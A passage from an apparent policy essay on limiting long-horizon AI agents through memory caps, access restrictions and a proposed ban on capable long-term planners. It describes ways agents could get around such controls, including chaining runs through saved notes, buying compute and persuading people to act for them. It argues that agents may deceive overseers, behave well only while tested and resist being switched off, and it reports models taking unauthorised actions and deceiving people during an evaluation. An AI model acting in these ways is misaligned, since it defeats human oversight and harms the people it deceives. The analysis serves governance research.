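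A limit on each session would restrict long plans only if the agent's lasting memory were also restricted. Ten short runs can do better than one long run when only one of the ten has to succeed. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that a single run of 10 million tokens solved 65.7 percent of tasks on average, while for 72.0 percent of tasks, at least one of ten runs of 1 million tokens succeeded. Ten separate runs of 10 million tokens would probably all have failed at The Last Ones, but if each run could leave notes for the next, they would amount to one run of 100 million tokens.

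Outsiders could ignore the cap. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so anyone with an unrestricted model could afford many of them. An agent with a bank account could also buy more computing power, which is why Trazzi and Yampolskiy assumed that software would have to prevent such purchases.

### Limits on access

An agent that can prepare payments but cannot add suppliers cannot carry out the payments fraud by itself, however much it remembers. The company would need a person to check and register each new supplier, which might take an hour a month. Deleting the agent's notes would disrupt honest bookkeeping much more, because the agent uses its notes every day but rarely has to add a supplier.

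Access limits require someone to know in advance which actions are dangerous. In the review of water filters, the harm came from ordinary editing, and only removing the right to edit would have prevented it. An agent may also persuade a person to do something the agent cannot do itself, for example by sending the clerk convincing documents for the fake cleaning firm.

The limits also have to hold in practice. Stratfor's *AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions and tried to deceive real people during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation. If an experienced government laboratory can have this problem while testing for dangerous behaviour, an ordinary company should not assume its own permissions are secure.

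### Restricting who may build long-term planners

All these measures try to contain an agent that already exists. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose intervening earlier. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent that plans over a long period has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because human interference could stop it from achieving its goal. The goal need not be malicious. An agent whose only goal was to maximise its reward would have a reason to stop people from switching the reward off.

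Cohen and colleagues also argue that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger, because an agent that would deceive its overseers to gain control has a reason to behave well while they are testing it. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and require developers to report relevant work to the authorities.

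If the argument is right, a memory cap is a poor substitute for a ban. A cap would leave the agent's incentive in place, and it would work only if it closed off every place the agent could store information. A ban would also avoid relying on tests like AISI's, which show what an agent can do when someone tells it to attack but give much less evidence of what it would choose to do.

The difficulty is deciding which systems the rule covers. Companies already sell models for software tasks that take a skilled person days. A strict threshold would forbid much of this business, while a loose one might permit the agents that Cohen and colleagues fear. The same model can also be a short-term assistant in one harness and run a simulated company for 500 days in another. Regulators would have to decide whether a customer has built a long-term planning agent by giving someone else's model a place to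 store notes and code that calls it repeatedly.
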